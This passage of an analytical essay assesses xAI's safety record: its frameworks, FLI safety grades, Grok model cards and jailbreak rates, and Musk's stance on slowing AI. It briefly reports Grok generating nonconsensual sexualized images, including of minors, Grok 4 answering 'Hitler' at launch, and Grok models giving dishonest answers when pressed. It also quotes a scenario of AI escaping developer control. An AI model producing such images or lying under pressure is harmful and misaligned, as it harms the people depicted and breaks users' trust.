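After that, xAI scaled about as fast as it could. *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI built its first large data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that by the third quarter of 2025, Colossus 2 would give xAI more training capacity in a single cluster than Meta or Anthropic had. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and said that May, in a stock market filing quoted by the programmer Willison, that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

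The same filing disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use part of the two data centers. xAI had already moved out of Colossus 1, and Anthropic took over all of it. The chips kept running for a competitor, so this wasn't restraint. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Ostrovsky that the deal suggested too little demand for xAI's own models. Musk rejected the idea that he was withdrawing from the race, writing that month, "I will never give up. Never," according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*.

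### Shared safety protocols

FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to write common safety rules together, but each company wrote its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including xAI.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety policies by February 2025. xAI (2025) met the deadline with a draft dated February 10, but the draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", which exempted every version of Grok that the company was selling or building. xAI promised an update within three months, but the full framework is dated August 20, six months after the draft.

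The nearest thing to a shared protocol came from European regulators. The current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, takes its four main risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had less influence. xAI cited the Forum's practices as a reference in the December 2025 version but omitted them from the matching sentence in the 2026 version.

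In the framework, xAI commits to developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". This resembles the letter's call for confidence that risks would be manageable. But xAI decides for itself what is acceptable, and it doesn't promise to establish that a model's effects will be good, which the letter also called for.

xAI's framework discusses loss of control with surprisingly little alarm for a company founded by Musk. The letter warned of losing control of civilization, and Musk told jurors that AI could kill everyone, but the framework calls the exact scenarios "speculative" and refers to a superintelligent system that "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". A reader of the framework alone would not guess that Musk considered this risk the main reason for xAI to exist. xAI does address the problem and says that it trains its models against deception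 and tests them in controlled environments.

### Outside audit and independent grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now grades AI companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth of eight companies in December 2025. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI seventh of nine in July 2026 and gave it a failing grade.

| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
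|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D | F | C+ | C | C |
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | C | D | B+ | B- | B- |

The graders found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. They also found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to release decisions, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding. The largest declines were in governance and information sharing. xAI did not return FLI's survey, though it had answered the previous one.

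Musk would find it hard to dismiss the graders as hostile, since one of the seven, Stuart Russell, had testified for him that spring. But the index relies mostly on what companies disclose, so it can't distinguish well between a careless company and a secretive one. FLI also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before xAI's current framework took effect.

Some of xAI's failings are common to the industry. The graders found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. They wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind "no formal audit". They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One grader said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The graders did not include xAI in this criticism,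 but its thresholds had already required little of it.

Every leading laboratory has fallen short of the letter's standard on outside audits. Unlike the top three, xAI had also done little in the other areas, including basic ones such as testing for dangerous abilities and explaining who is accountable.

### Confidence before release

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Other laboratories had published theirs late, but xAI appeared to have skipped the step, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company said it had tested the model internally. On launch day, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts when they asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Later, when they asked for its surname, it consistently answered "Hitler", as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* recounted.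 xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about six weeks after the launch.

xAI may have had private grounds for confidence in Grok 4, but it gave outsiders nothing to check until the public was already using the model, and the launch-day behavior suggests that its testing had missed fairly obvious problems.

Its documentation has since improved. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, dated August 12, 2026, runs to about 40 pages. xAI published it as SpaceXAI, the name it took that July. The card reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in a general test and 0.04% of standard "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The jailbreak figure was 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On another set of attacks, StrongREJECT, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

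xAI ran most of these safety tests itself. It did give outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without safeguards, and it says they confirmed its findings on cyber capabilities, but it doesn't name them. Outside firms ran many of the tests of coding and office work, for which xAI does name its partners. Five days after the original date, it corrected several results, including those on self-harm and honesty.

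FLI's graders had faulted xAI for having no data on whether its models could do AI research, an ability that could speed up the development of more powerful systems. The Grok 4.6 card includes tests of this ability but treats it mainly as a selling point. The tests appear under the heading "R&D enablement", where higher scores are good for customers.

### The sexual images made with Grok

In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described filters meant to reject requests for several kinds of dangerous content, including child sexual abuse material. Within weeks, people were using Grok on X, Musk's social network, to make sexual images of women and minors without their consent.

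xAI had added Grok to X in December 2024 for paying users, who could tag the chatbot in a post and have it publish an edited picture in reply. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, people now suing the company say that users quickly began asking it to remove women's clothes. In December 2025 xAI opened image generation to everyone on X. It restricted the feature again on January 8, 2026. One group of researchers estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images, according to a Reuters report by Satter, Wang and Dastin.

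xAI said in January that it had added measures to block sexualized images of real people, and that it stopped users from generating such content where it was illegal. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That was a narrow denial. Many of the pictures showed people in underwear or revealing bikinis, and some of those people were minors. In a later filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed that Grok had generated explicit images, including content involving minors, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

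The legal consequences are still unfolding:

- Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over images of herself, Law360 (2026) reported. California's attorney general demanded that the company stop creating and distributing such images and opened an investigation.
- Authorities in Britain, Canada, Brazil and elsewhere also opened inquiries, which were continuing in April. That month Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors.
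- Four people are seeking to bring a class action in San José. xAI wants to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. KQED reported after the company's July renaming that the judge had yet to rule on the pause. He had rejected xAI's challenge to an order letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. Musk is not a defendant.
- In August SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, according to Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. That also covers privacy and patent disputes, so it is not an estimate of what the images will cost.

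The letter's limit doesn't clearly cover an image editor, but the episode still shows a lot about how xAI decided a product was ready. If the plaintiffs are right about what paying users were doing, the company had a year's warning before it gave the tool to everyone. The risk was also much easier to foresee than the ones in the letter.

The tests in the Grok 4.6 card don't show whether xAI has fixed the problem. The card reports that the model complied with none of the requests in the child safety test, but Grok 4.6 produces only text. xAI had not yet added the model to X when it published the card.

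### The case for building a safer competitor

Musk's defense starts from a point FLI shared, that one company pausing alone achieves little. Ostrovsky cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Grok was still about five months behind OpenAI's latest model in May 2026. Stopping alone would have ruined xAI and hardly delayed the most advanced systems. Musk made a version of this argument at a Y Combinator event in June 2025, saying that AI was coming whether or not he took part and that he would rather participate than watch.

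A careful competitor could also show that safety testing needn't ruin a business, give cautious researchers somewhere to work, and keep one company from dominating the technology. This reasoning isn't unusual or obviously insincere. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their company as the more responsible one.

But the argument about acting alone excuses only xAI's scaling. xAI didn't need its rivals' agreement to test Grok 4 properly, publish the results on time, build a safety team or hold back an image tool until it worked safely. These steps take money and time, but far less than a pause would, and several competitors took more of them than xAI did.

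The other half of the defense depends on xAI being safer. Musk conceded at trial that its for-profit structure makes this harder, and FLI's grades suggest that xAI is not safer. One could object that the grades measure paperwork, while Musk was betting that a truth-seeking AI would be safer by nature. xAI's own figures allow a rough check of whether its AI is truth-seeking. In its internal test, Grok 4.6 made unsupported claims in 1.7% of answers, compared with 0.98% for Grok 4.5, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. When testers pressed the models to lie, the rate of dishonest answers rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6.

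Those numbers are respectable, but they don't show a clear lead over competitors or steady progress. They also can't show whether a truthful AI would care about people.

### What Musk now says about slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies should increase AI's capabilities more slowly. Musk replied on X, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

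Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators employee-level access, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would take the same step. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything. President Trump attacked the idea within days. *Dario Is Right*, a commentary (Grech, 2026), noted on September 17 that Musk had not spoken up for it since.

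Musk had again endorsed restraint for the whole industry without promising any of his own. His interests may again have favored it, since a slowdown tends to help companies that are behind. In July he had called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Unlike in 2023, everyone knew he ran a competitor. Anthropic had also made the proposal this time, so it would be hard to portray it as a trick by companies trying to catch up.

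SpaceX released Grok 4.7 nine days after his reply (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). The model came with a model card covering its safeguards (Cursor, *Introducing Grok 4.7*). The release didn't contradict what he had endorsed, because Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, and Altman likewise said that pacing would not mean stopping (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

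Grok 5 would be a better test of whether Musk meant it. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that in August he had told investors he planned to release the model before the end of the year. In his reply to Amodei, Musk did not say whether that plan would change.
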